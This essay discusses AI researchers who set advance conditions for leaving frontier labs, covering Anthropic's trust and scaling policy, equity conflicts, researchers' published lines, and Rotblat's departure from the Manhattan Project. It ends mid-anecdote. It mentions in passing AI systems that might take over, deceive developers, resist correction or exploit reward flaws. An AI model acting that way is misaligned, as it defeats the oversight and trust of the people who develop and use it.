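# Quit Conditions: AI Researchers Who Decide in Advance When They Would Leave, and the Scientists Who Resigned Before Them

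## What is a quit condition, and what is it meant to prevent?

A quit condition is a statement, made in advance, of what would lead a person to leave an organisation. For example, a researcher taking a safety job at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, might write that they will leave if the company abolishes its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to choose most of the board. Some people who work on AI safety at companies building advanced AI keep such conditions, privately or in public. They want to avoid staying through events that would have put them off joining, which can happen when each small step looks acceptable.

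### Why people work at companies they think dangerous

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Some of their own safety staff think the technology could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade, Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic when he announced the move in a November 2025 essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology destroys humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that.

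The usual reason for joining an AI company anyway is that some useful work is much easier to do from inside. Carlsmith lists alignment research on the newest models, public demonstrations of alarming model behaviour, better industry norms and support for the right regulation. This reasoning rests on the belief that if one careful company stopped, others would still build the same systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes considering whether to work in the field at all and concluding that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

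These reasons for working at the company hold only while it keeps doing the useful things and the person's own work there helps. Carlsmith writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would. Someone who writes a quit condition is trying to describe in advance what would end their reasons for staying.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms "exit", for leaving an organisation that has gone wrong, and "voice", for trying to change it by speaking up. A quit condition is a promise to exit, but it can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might actually leave.

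These conditions often mention two Anthropic institutions. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Directors ordinarily answer only to stockholders, but Anthropic reasoned that a product that might harm everybody calls for directors who also answer to someone else. The company expects the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range risks, and to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong forum user loops (2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats by October 2026.

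The other is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first released in September 2023, in which Anthropic sets out the safeguards its models require as they become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. A September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats the RSP as an example of an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays the model if they are not ready. Anthropic has since reorganised the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and a scheme of risk reports with outside review.

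### The parts of a condition

A quit condition is an if-then commitment made by one person. A complete one specifies a trigger, the evidence that counts, someone to judge, a promised action and a date for the next review, but most people who write one include only the trigger.

The trigger is the event or finding that sets the condition off. A trigger such as "the company abolishes the trust" would miss several ways the trust could lose its hold on the board without being abolished. Anthropic built in a "failsafe" that lets large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board's nominating committee can also refuse to approve the trust's choice for one of its four directors and hand the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic has put its president,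 Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story on Anthropic's stock-market filing. The board has seven seats, so the trust would lose its majority if it lost control of that one.

Vacancies and job moves can have a similar effect. When loops wrote, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, with the chief executive breaking ties. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a trustee left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Each of these changes may be harmless, and the trust can fill an empty seat whenever it likes. But someone with a quit condition who hasn't decided in advance whether such changes count will have to decide when they happen, with a salary and a team at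 stake.

A researcher may also lack the evidence to tell whether a quit condition has been met. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is available to outsiders, and loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished as of early October 2026. A researcher whose condition depends on that agreement could miss the trigger, or hear of it only as a rumour. The Carnegie primer describes a related problem for companies. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, so companies run easier tests and leave a buffer, acting when the results suggest that the dangerous capability is near. A researcher can leave a similar buffer, for instance by treating notice of a stockholder vote on the trust's powers as the trigger, without waiting for the result.

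The person who would have to resign nearly always judges whether the condition has been met, which is convenient but also the weak point. A friend outside the company could judge doubtful cases. "Leave" could mean resigning that week or after the next project ships, either silently or with a public explanation.

The review date matters because what conditions refer to keeps changing. Someone who wrote in May 2025 that they would leave over a serious violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had version 2.2 in mind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a quite different structure. Without a set date to reread and openly rewrite the condition, its author may find that it no longer refers to anything. That is one form of erosion, the loss of a condition's force over time without an open decision to drop it.

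A fuller version of the opening example might say that the researcher will give notice within sixty days if the trust can no longer choose a majority of the board on its own authority. The evidence would be the certificate of incorporation and stock-market filings. A named friend would decide doubtful cases, and the two of them would reread the condition every January. The staff-vote rule might already have triggered this version, though it would not have triggered the one-line version.

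### Hard, soft and review lines

The opening example is a hard line, meaning that its trigger is an observable event. Two people who disagree about everything else in AI could agree on whether it had happened. But a hard line covers only what its author foresaw, so a company can do a great deal of harm without crossing it.

A soft line depends on the person's own later judgement, as when someone promises to leave if they conclude that the company does net harm. It covers every case, including the ones nobody imagined, but the job may have distorted the judgement it relies on. Soft lines also need more careful wording than they usually get. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but adds that this is not decisive, because a person's own work can do good inside a harmful institution. "I will leave if the company does net harm" is therefore a different condition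 from "I will leave if my work there does net harm", and someone who writes down the first but believes in the second will not keep to what they wrote.

With a review line, the person only has to reconsider staying when the trigger occurs. Carlsmith's essay contains something close to one. If working at Anthropic turns out to prevent the amount and type of public writing that Carlsmith wants to do, that will be "a strong reason to leave", but Carlsmith does not promise to go.

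The same passage illustrates the difference between a condition on joining and a condition on staying. Before accepting the job, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that the company would sign off on public writing about the work done there, and that Carlsmith could otherwise write freely as long as it was clear that the views were personal. This was a condition on joining, and a candidate can turn the job down if the company refuses. A condition on staying has to hold for years, while reasons to remain accumulate. Some of those reasons are good (an experienced insider may have influence that a new recruit lacks), so a person can sensibly stay at a company they would no longer join. But a wide gap between a person's standards for joining and for staying deserves suspicion.

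Conditions also differ in who knows about them. Only the author can notice when a private condition lapses. If the author shares it with a friend or colleague, that person has standing to ask about it, and if it is public, everybody does. The blogger lovkush argues that staff at frontier companies, especially those who fear a catastrophe, have a duty to publish their red lines regularly. An Anthropic researcher who heard the idea from lovkush at a party predicted a checkbox exercise in which people paste in a standard statement with no consequences. As a fallback, lovkush suggested that people state publicly every six months, in a short post, that they have weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. lovkush argues that few people would post this without having done the thinking, whereas someone might honestly post a list of red lines and later change their mind.

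This is one conversation, which lovkush admits to only half remembering, and nobody in it had data. Still, the researcher's objection seems right about vague conditions and wrong about specific ones. It is hard to paste in a condition that names a document, a date and a person who will check. A public condition can also be collective, as in a pledge to stop work that takes effect only if enough others sign. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* argues that the signatures alone would carry more weight than another open letter, because signers express a willingness to make a personal sacrifice.

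### The argument for deciding in advance

Why write any of this down early, when a thoughtful person could just pay attention and leave when it seems right? The case for doing so goes roughly like this:

1. AI development advances in small steps, and there is no single moment at which anyone decides whether to build something dangerous.
2. People compare each step with the one before, so each looks acceptable even where the whole distance would not have.
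3. A job shapes the judgement of the person who does it, through pay, friendships, loyalty and the information that reaches them.
4. A standard that a person fixes before the job can shape it is therefore a better guide to when to leave than that person's judgement at the time.

Premises 2 and 3 are distinct, though easy to confuse. A hypothetical researcher will tolerate any new model that raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by no more than one percentage point over the previous model. If each of the next twenty models adds half a point, all of them pass, and the estimate rises by ten points in total. If the researcher had instead capped the total increase at five points from the start, the eleventh model would have exceeded the cap.

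The estimates in that example can be honest and unbiased throughout, since the problem comes entirely from the moving baseline. Premise 2 is therefore a reason to have a fixed standard, but not a reason to fix it before joining. A ceiling written in the researcher's second year would still prevent further drift, and a year of inside knowledge might make it a better ceiling. Premise 3 gives the reason to set the ceiling before the first day of work.

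The first three premises are empirical. Premise 1 is only partly true of Anthropic. The RSP went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months, which fits the picture of small steps. But version 3.0 itself was a plainly visible reorganisation, and the October 2026 stock-market filing publicly set out who would control the company, including the 50.1 percent of votes on certain matters that went to its seven co-founders. Moments of decision do occur, at least for people who have marked them in advance. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about psychology. The relevant evidence includes experiments on whether people do what they said they would, and the history of the Manhattan Project, which the physicist Joseph Rotblat left while most colleagues stayed. The fourth step also depends on the unstated assumption that people act on the standards they write. If they mostly don't, writing a standard early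 is no better than writing it late.

Carlsmith, writing shortly before starting the job, raises a doubt about that fourth step. Carlsmith accepts that a company can be an echo chamber and that salary and equity can distort a person's views, and planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently and to arrange personal finances so that leaving would be comfortable. But Carlsmith declined to promise never to move closer to the views of other Anthropic staff, seeing no strong enough reason to mistrust conclusions not yet reached. Insiders learn things that outsiders cannot, so some changes of mind are corrections, though a correction probably feels much the same as a distortion to the person changing their mind.

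How much this weakens the argument depends on the line. A person can tell from documents whether a trust can still choose most of a board. Years inside the company add little to their ability to read those documents but give them plenty of reasons to read them generously, so an early hard line makes sense there. Whether the company does more harm than good is harder to judge in advance, because much of the relevant evidence is confidential and the person will know far more after two years than before the first day. A standard set that early could easily be too strict or too lenient, so a review line, with an outsider taking part in the review, seems better.

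## What conditions have AI researchers set for themselves?

Very few people at frontier AI companies have published the conditions under which they would leave. The fullest example is a comment on the LessWrong forum by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who joined in 2021. Most of what other researchers have published is looser, such as a general intention to leave if joining turns out to be a mistake, or rules about which projects to accept.

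### An Anthropic employee's written lines

Hatfield-Dodds was replying to an essay that accused Anthropic's early researchers of speeding up AI while claiming to put safety first. Hatfield-Dodds strongly disagreed, and added that if Anthropic crossed any of "my written lines", the response would be to quit. Another user asked what the lines were. Hatfield-Dodds gave four examples of what would lead to quitting:

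- concluding that Anthropic is, on balance, bad for the world
- Anthropic abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement
- Anthropic violating its Responsible Scaling Policy severely or wilfully, or misleading the public about it
- losing trust in the integrity of Anthropic's leadership

These commitments are only a sample. Hatfield-Dodds was not comfortable publishing a full or exact list, so outsiders don't know how many others there are or how strict they are. Holding some back is sensible, since managers who know exactly what would make a researcher quit can stop just short of it. Hatfield-Dodds wrote some of the commitments before joining the company and others, including those about the trust and the RSP, after joining, as the topics came up.

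Hatfield-Dodds described some of the lines as hard and others as soft, but did not label the four examples. The first and last are clearly soft, because only Hatfield-Dodds can say when they are met. The line about the trust is the closest to hard, because anyone could observe the abolition, though people could disagree about whether a replacement was good. The RSP line depends partly on an event, the breach of a written policy, but calling the breach "severe" or "wilful" is a judgement, and whether a company has misled the public is often a matter of opinion. None of the four is entirely hard, though the unpublished ones may be.

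Hatfield-Dodds also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. This removes money from the judgement of whether Anthropic is bad for the world, but doesn't settle what would make it so. Including donations was shrewd, because someone who would be ashamed to stay for the money might happily stay for the charities it would go to.

Other users soon found the wording ambiguous. One asked whether "severe or wilful" applied only to violations of the RSP or also to misleading the public about it. This user thought Anthropic had somewhat wilfully left a convenient misconception about the policy uncorrected, but did not consider this severe. If the phrase applied only to violations, a fairly small deception would be enough to meet the condition.

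The same user then asked what would happen if the trust continued to exist but exercised no meaningful oversight, with Anthropic's leadership strongly influencing who joined the board. The user thought this was already the case. Hatfield-Dodds answered that formal control of the board, which the trust has, is very different from influence over it. Anthropic also consults the trust on changes to the RSP and sends it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The user accepted the point about formal power but still doubted the trust's power in practice. To settle that doubt, the user wanted measures such as full-time trustees, or an alignment researcher who reported to the trust and whom Anthropic could not fire.

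Both could be right, because they were talking about different things. But a trust that deferred to management on every appointment would never set off Hatfield-Dodds's published trigger. Hatfield-Dodds would presumably handle that case under one of the soft lines.

The RSP line became more precise later, after Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy. A user who thought that the new version betrayed the old one asked what would count as a wilful violation. Without examples, the user argued, the RSP line would add nothing to the line about Anthropic being bad for the world. Hatfield-Dodds did not regard the new version as a violation, since changing a policy is a different act from breaking it, and gave five illustrations of what would be one:

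1. going ahead with a model on the argument that it adds little to existing risk, without approval from the board and the trust
2. breaking the commitments on pausing and safety measures that apply when Anthropic is in the lead
3. putting knowingly misleading content in a risk report
4. redacting too much from the risk reports that outside reviewers see
5. retaliating against someone who reports non-compliance

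These triggers are much better than the original phrase, and Hatfield-Dodds gave them only after a stranger persisted with a question. Several are still hard to see from outside. Only a few people at Anthropic might know about a missing approval or a quiet act of retaliation, so the line works best for an employee who is likely to hear about such things. Hatfield-Dodds also kept the soft lines as a fallback, so a sufficiently bad change to the policy could trigger one of them even if it violated nothing.

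None of the four published examples mentions the behavior of AI models. A model that deceived its developers or resisted correction would count as a reason to leave only if it changed Hatfield-Dodds's view of the company.

### Carlsmith's statement, and the question about equity

Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay on joining Anthropic contains no fixed list of conditions for leaving. Besides the review line about public writing, Carlsmith wrote only that if working at Anthropic came to seem like a mistake, Carlsmith hoped to admit it and leave. No event, date or outside judge is attached to this condition. Carlsmith also thought the most likely reason for leaving was the chance to do better work elsewhere, rather than the ethics of working at an AI company. Outsiders would learn very little about Anthropic from a departure for that reason.

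After Carlsmith remarked that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, a reader asked what conditions would make that right. The reader quoted Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and had answered a similar question in an interview, speaking personally. Karnofsky declined to name a level of capability at which to stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, Karnofsky would want no part in building it and would turn to safety research. If the AI might be able to take over and might want to, but nobody could be sure, Karnofsky would ask what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might frighten governments and other companies into acting, or they might laugh and carry on.

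This is a serious argument against hard lines about the technology, because a pause that a test result justifies in one political climate could be pointless in another. But it applies better to companies than to individuals. One researcher's resignation will rarely influence a government, so the researcher can give more weight to the simpler question of whether they are willing to take part.

Carlsmith had planned to manage personal finances so that leaving would be comfortable. A commenter thought this was not enough and asked why Carlsmith was taking equity in the company at all. Carlsmith's job was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. The commenter argued that someone in that position should make sure they would not lose a huge sum if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

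Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Equity might bias a person's beliefs about safety, or the person might see the situation accurately and still prefer the outcome that paid them, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. Refusing equity would help with both problems, though people also worry about losing their salary if they make trouble.

In favor of accepting the equity, Carlsmith listed the good that donations could do, along with freedom, security, money for independent projects, help for family and perhaps the cost of raising children, and acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule to encourage. If only safety staff gave up their equity, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some strong researchers would take the better-paid jobs. Carlsmith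 decided to accept the equity for now, keep discussing it with colleagues and outside friends, and give it up later if that came to seem right.

The reasons are sensible, but the plan is a weak safeguard. It postpones the decision to a time when the shares may be worth far more and Carlsmith will have spent longer among colleagues who also hold them. Carlsmith could make the plan firmer by setting a date for a final decision before the shares vest, meaning before Carlsmith owns them, and by asking a friend who holds no AI shares to take part in that decision.

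Another Anthropic employee who holds equity doubted that it mattered much. This employee had argued inside the company for commercially costly measures and could not recall ever thinking about the value of the shares while doing so. A commenter objected that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk, but thought other pressures were far stronger: the views of friends and colleagues, a stable and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of having inside information. Nobody in the exchange had evidence beyond introspection. If the employee is right, Hatfield-Dodds's promise to ignore pay addresses the smaller part of the problem, and a person would need a separate plan for the social pressures.

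Donation matching could also make an altruistic employee more reluctant than a selfish one to damage the share price. One Anthropic employee said the company matches donated equity three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. At the three-to-one rate, charity receives four dollars for every dollar of equity pledged.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the safety of AI, left two months before any shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that this left no financial reason to talk up the company's value, which matters because many people dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's equity had made the same point, but added that inside a company, a colleague who also stands to lose money may be more persuasive.

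### leogao's rules about which projects to accept

In 2026, the OpenAI researcher leogao proposed a pledge for safety staff that covers what they do at work but not when they should leave. People who took it would promise not to work on capabilities, meaning anything that makes AI models more able. Before accepting any project, even one the company called safety work, they would consider whether it did more good than harm, and refuse it if it did not. They would resist the promotions and respect that capabilities work, or "fake safety" work, can bring. Under a later addition, they would also stay in touch with people outside the frontier companies whose views on safety they respected, and open their plans to those people's criticism.

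leogao had never formally pledged any of this but reported following roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI, and intended to continue. The pledge would have ruled out improving reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. It would also have ruled out work on model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. leogao had been offered many chances to do such work and had taken none of them. The nearest leogao came was research on how RLHF goes wrong when a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward, with the aim of studying the failure rather than making the method work better.

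Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on such a specification. Carlsmith and leogao are both worried about AI and want to do only work that helps, but leogao refuses on principle the kind of job that Carlsmith changed companies to take. This suggests that the promise to do only beneficial work, which is open to interpretation, does very little by itself to determine which jobs a researcher will accept. For leogao, the decision depends mostly on the ban on capabilities work.

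Other users objected to that ban. RLHF began as safety research and also made AI products far more useful, and one commenter expected the same of future alignment methods, so that anyone who avoided all capabilities work would end up avoiding alignment work too. Another proposed dropping the ban and choosing projects close to the greatest good a person could do, counting any boost to capabilities against a project. A third user preferred leogao's version, arguing that people naturally overestimate the good they do and underestimate how much they advance capabilities. A strict rule will sometimes forbid useful work, but it is usually defended because it leaves less room for self-deception. One user still saw a drawback, since people who have promised to do only beneficial work have an extra motive to convince themselves that their current work qualifies.

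A rule about projects has the advantage of being tested more often than a quit condition. A researcher may accept or refuse several projects in a year, and refusing one is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. leogao could therefore point to five years of practice, whereas someone with a quit condition may not know whether they would honour it until it is met. But the rule does not depend on what the employer does, so leogao could follow it fully even if OpenAI abandoned all its safeguards.

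Some users doubted that people would keep such pledges when doing so required a large sacrifice. In *why i left google deepmind*, Alex Turner described resigning over the company's conduct, and one user cited the reaction to the resignation as a sign of how lightly people take even public promises. Another suggested that employees should donate part of their pay to safety causes to offset the harm of their work. Critics replied that this would give employees one more reason to keep earning, and one recommended giving everything above roughly $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity. That would remove the financial motive to stay, which Hatfield-Dodds had only promised to ignore.

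### Saunders's principles

After resigning from OpenAI, William Saunders published eight principles in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). Saunders had spent three years there on teams preparing for AGI, roughly AI that can do most things a person can, and for the more capable systems that might follow. During that time, Saunders sometimes imagined being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s and wondered what could have guided a physicist who was misinformed or subtly influenced by colleagues. Saunders proposed that people in that position adopt rules that would work tolerably well even if their understanding of the situation were wrong.

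The third principle is the closest to a quit condition. It applies to anyone who justifies a harmful step by arguing that it would be better for them to win a race than for somebody else to. They should write down when they would stop racing and have a plan for stopping. Saunders gives two conditions to include. One is a lead big enough that they don't need to go faster. The other is a change in them or their rivals that means their winning would no longer do as much good. Saunders thought it unrealistic for an AI company to send everyone home, but a company could stop making its models more capable and work on making them reliable.

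These conditions follow from the reason for taking part. Many safety researchers stay mainly because other companies would build the same systems anyway. If that stopped being true, they would lose their main reason for staying, even if their employer hadn't broken any promises. Hatfield-Dodds's four examples don't directly cover this case, since they concern Anthropic's conduct and effects. A researcher who joined for that reason could add a condition such as "I will reconsider if the other leading companies agree to stop and mine does not."

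The eighth principle is about noticing when one can no longer follow the others. Saunders lists these warning signs: leaders withhold important information, a person is cut off from power, bad decisions go uncorrected, those in charge are neither trustworthy nor accountable, and nobody seriously considers alternatives. Saunders found it hard to know how to respond but thought leaving was the safest default. These signs all require judgement, but they are more useful than just saying that trust has been lost, because a person can check them one at a time and discuss them with somebody else.

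Saunders began thinking about the principles during an argument at OpenAI over its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring and handling dangerous capabilities. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew was at the "Critical" level, which covered systems that might cause millions of deaths or improve themselves out of control. A senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels of risk unless it first reduced the risk, and OpenAI adopted that commitment.

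That was a success for voice, but Saunders still had doubts. The chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the safety advisers. Saunders also saw almost no serious attempt to follow the principles about racing. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Saunders then lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the leadership's good faith, and eventually resigned.

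Saunders had meant to leave fairly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. But OpenAI presented departing staff with agreements under which they could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and it kept these agreements secret from current employees. This destroyed what trust Saunders had left. OpenAI later came under pressure and took steps to withdraw the arrangement. Anyone writing a quit condition therefore has reason to read their exit terms early, since the company may be able to restrict what they say by threatening even shares they already own.

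Saunders's essay is weaker evidence for deciding in advance than it first appears, because Saunders developed the principles while already working at OpenAI and growing uneasy, and published them after deciding to leave. Readers cannot tell how far the principles guided the resignation and how far they explain it in hindsight. They are probably more useful to later researchers, who can adopt them before starting a job.

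### Proposals for public lines and regular reviews

Several people outside the companies have suggested ways to get more researchers to set conditions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that staff publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider changing course, and "red lines", at which they would definitely change course. Yellow lines are the same as review lines. The commenter also recommended spending much less than an AI company pays and keeping a social life outside it, so that neither money nor friendships would make leaving too painful.

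The commenter began by observing that almost everyone who joins an organisation to improve it expects to influence colleagues more than colleagues influence them. They cannot all be right, because the total influence people give must equal the total they receive. This doesn't show which of them are wrong, and some newcomers do change the places they join. But a new employee has good reason to doubt the expectation and to plan for the possibility that the company will change them.

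A critic of Anthropic's leadership asked its employees whether they could record in advance what evidence would make them leave. An employee might decide, for example, that three broken safety commitments in a year would show that the leadership could not be trusted, even if none of them alone seemed worth resigning over. Such a condition could catch slow deterioration that a list of forbidden acts would miss.

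At the party where an Anthropic capabilities researcher dismissed published red lines as box-ticking, the researcher and lovkush also discussed an alternative to the public statement every six months that lovkush had suggested as a fallback. The researcher would instead talk privately every six months with someone outside the company, perhaps lovkush, to explore their own views. The researcher disliked the idea at first and expected an inquisition by AI safety people. lovkush offered to hold the conversations one to one, on the researcher's terms, with freedom to stop at any time.

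The researcher then started to ask in return whether lovkush would welcome a discussion every six months about the big things in lovkush's own life, but stopped halfway because both could see that the answer was yes. When lovkush asked whether AI could cause human extinction within the next few decades, the researcher immediately agreed that it could. They parted without exchanging contact details. lovkush concluded that part of the researcher believed they should not be working at Anthropic, but that is a lot to infer from a half-remembered party conversation, and the researcher may have just been polite.

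Even so, the private conversation looks like the best of these proposals. An outsider can keep asking what a phrase means, as the forum user did when Hatfield-Dodds gave five concrete examples of an RSP violation. It also avoids the box-ticking problem, since there is no standard text to paste in. But nobody else learns the result, so the conversation puts no pressure on the company.

Researchers could also agree on triggers that concern the technology instead of their employer. *‘AI Emergency Eject Criteria’ Survey* asked AI researchers in a short form what properties an AI system would have to demonstrate before they would agree to halt AI development completely. The organiser hoped to find answers that at least 70 percent of them shared. Commenters worried that only people who already knew the arguments about AI risk would respond, and that the form would confuse anyone else. One later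 asked what had become of the project, but the discussion contains no results.

The question was about stopping the whole field, so a researcher could answer it without promising to do anything personally. A shared answer would still have been useful for quit conditions, because an alarming result is harder for one person to explain away if most of their profession agreed beforehand that it would be alarming. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* comes closer to a personal commitment by proposing a survey of staff at frontier companies to find out which version of a conditional pledge to stop work, if any, they would sign publicly.

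By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies in favour of international work on ways to pace AI development. They included 533 Anthropic employees and 330 OpenAI employees. lovkush thinks that the signatories in particular owe the public a regular account of their red lines. But signing was a much smaller step than publishing a quit condition. Anthropic's chief executive signed too, so nobody there was defying their employer, and signatories did not have to say what they would do if governments ignored them. Even so, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

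## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave the Manhattan Project when others stayed?

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left in December 1944, about seven months before the first test, after hearing that the Germans had given up on building one. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but nearly all of them stayed.

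Rotblat never wrote a quit condition, but his reason for joining worked like one. He described his departure in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Historians have since found problems with his account, though not with its outline.

### Joining to deter Hitler

In early 1939, while still in Warsaw, Rotblat found that a uranium atom releases spare neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more atoms, and he calculated that the whole reaction might take less than a microsecond, causing an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he thought a scientist should not work on such a thing and tried to forget about it. But much of the research on splitting uranium came from Germany, and he worried that physicists there might not have the same scruples.

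That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Over the following months he worked out a justification for building a bomb. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one, so the Allies needed their own to prevent any from being used. He was still unsure in August, when he visited Warsaw and asked his old teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein would never have done such work himself but declined to advise, according to the passages of the essay in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*. Rotblat had also hoped to bring his wife, Tola, back to England, but she was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought she should not travel, writes his biographer, Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. He went back alone. Germany invaded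 Poland a few days later and overran it within weeks. Rotblat then proposed to Chadwick that they start work on the bomb.

Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that he had worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Someone with only one reason for doing something should stop when that reason no longer holds. So although Rotblat doesn't report having thought this far ahead in 1939, he had in effect committed himself to working on the bomb only as long as Germany might get one.

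Rotblat's condition for leaving depended on a fact about Germany, so it could be met even if the people running the project behaved perfectly well. In this respect it was unlike most of the conditions that Zac Hatfield-Dodds published about Anthropic, and closer to William Saunders's suggestion that people who join a race should write down what would end their reason for racing.

### Months of doubt

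Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 as a member of Chadwick's British team. The agreement between Britain and the United States allowed only British subjects to take part, and several other refugees on the team became citizens overnight. Rotblat refused citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland after the war, and the team sailed without him. Two weeks later Chadwick persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to make an exception.

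Rotblat began to doubt the German threat almost as soon as he arrived at Los Alamos. He saw how much money, labour and industry the Americans were using, in a country the war had barely touched, and the bomb was still far from ready. It seemed very unlikely that Germany could do the same while losing a war. He even said in the National Security Archive interview that he saw "from the beginning" that his presence was not really justified. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

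Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks in March 1944 when Groves came to dinner one evening. According to Rotblat's essay, most of which is available as *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Neither Rotblat nor Chadwick replied, but Rotblat called it a "disagreeable shock". Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that he was helping to betray an ally.

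Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room in the morning to hear the BBC news on a special radio, and sometimes he stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat had never thought about the bomb in those terms.

Even so, he kept working. Late in 1944 Chadwick, who had moved to Washington, returned for a visit and told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, according to intelligence reports. Rotblat decided to leave and told Chadwick within days.

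Near the end of his life, Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books by e-mail that Groves's remark at dinner had shocked him, but that the news about Germany had made him leave. This fits his original reasoning. The remark made him unhappy about staying, but as long as Hitler might still get a bomb, he thought the Allies needed one too, whatever Groves hoped to do with it afterwards.

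The delay is harder to explain. In 1939 the possibility of a German bomb was enough to make Rotblat start work, but in 1944 he needed an intelligence report before he would stop. That asymmetry has a good defence, since leaving too early might have helped Hitler win, while staying a few months too long would do much less harm. But Rotblat doesn't seem to have decided in advance how sure he needed to be, or exactly what he needed to be sure of. A catalogue note at Digital Commonwealth on another of his interviews gives a different trigger, his realisation that the American bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. The essay mentions both. If he had decided in advance to leave once a German bomb looked very unlikely before the end of the war, he might have left in the spring or summer of 1944.

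He also relied on Chadwick for the evidence, because his condition for leaving depended on a fact that an enemy state kept secret and that a physicist in New Mexico had no way to check.

### Getting out

Chadwick was unhappy about Rotblat's request to leave and warned that it would cause a lot of unpleasantness with the Americans. Rotblat reported to Chadwick, not to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, but he still needed a release from Captain Peer de Silva, the laboratory's head of security.

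De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to the Soviet-held part of Poland, parachute in, and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had been following Rotblat for months. He had broken a security rule by visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, whom he said he was trying to help. Chadwick had known about every visit, but the violation still left Rotblat vulnerable. But the agents had included dates and places for the incriminating conversations, and Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere.

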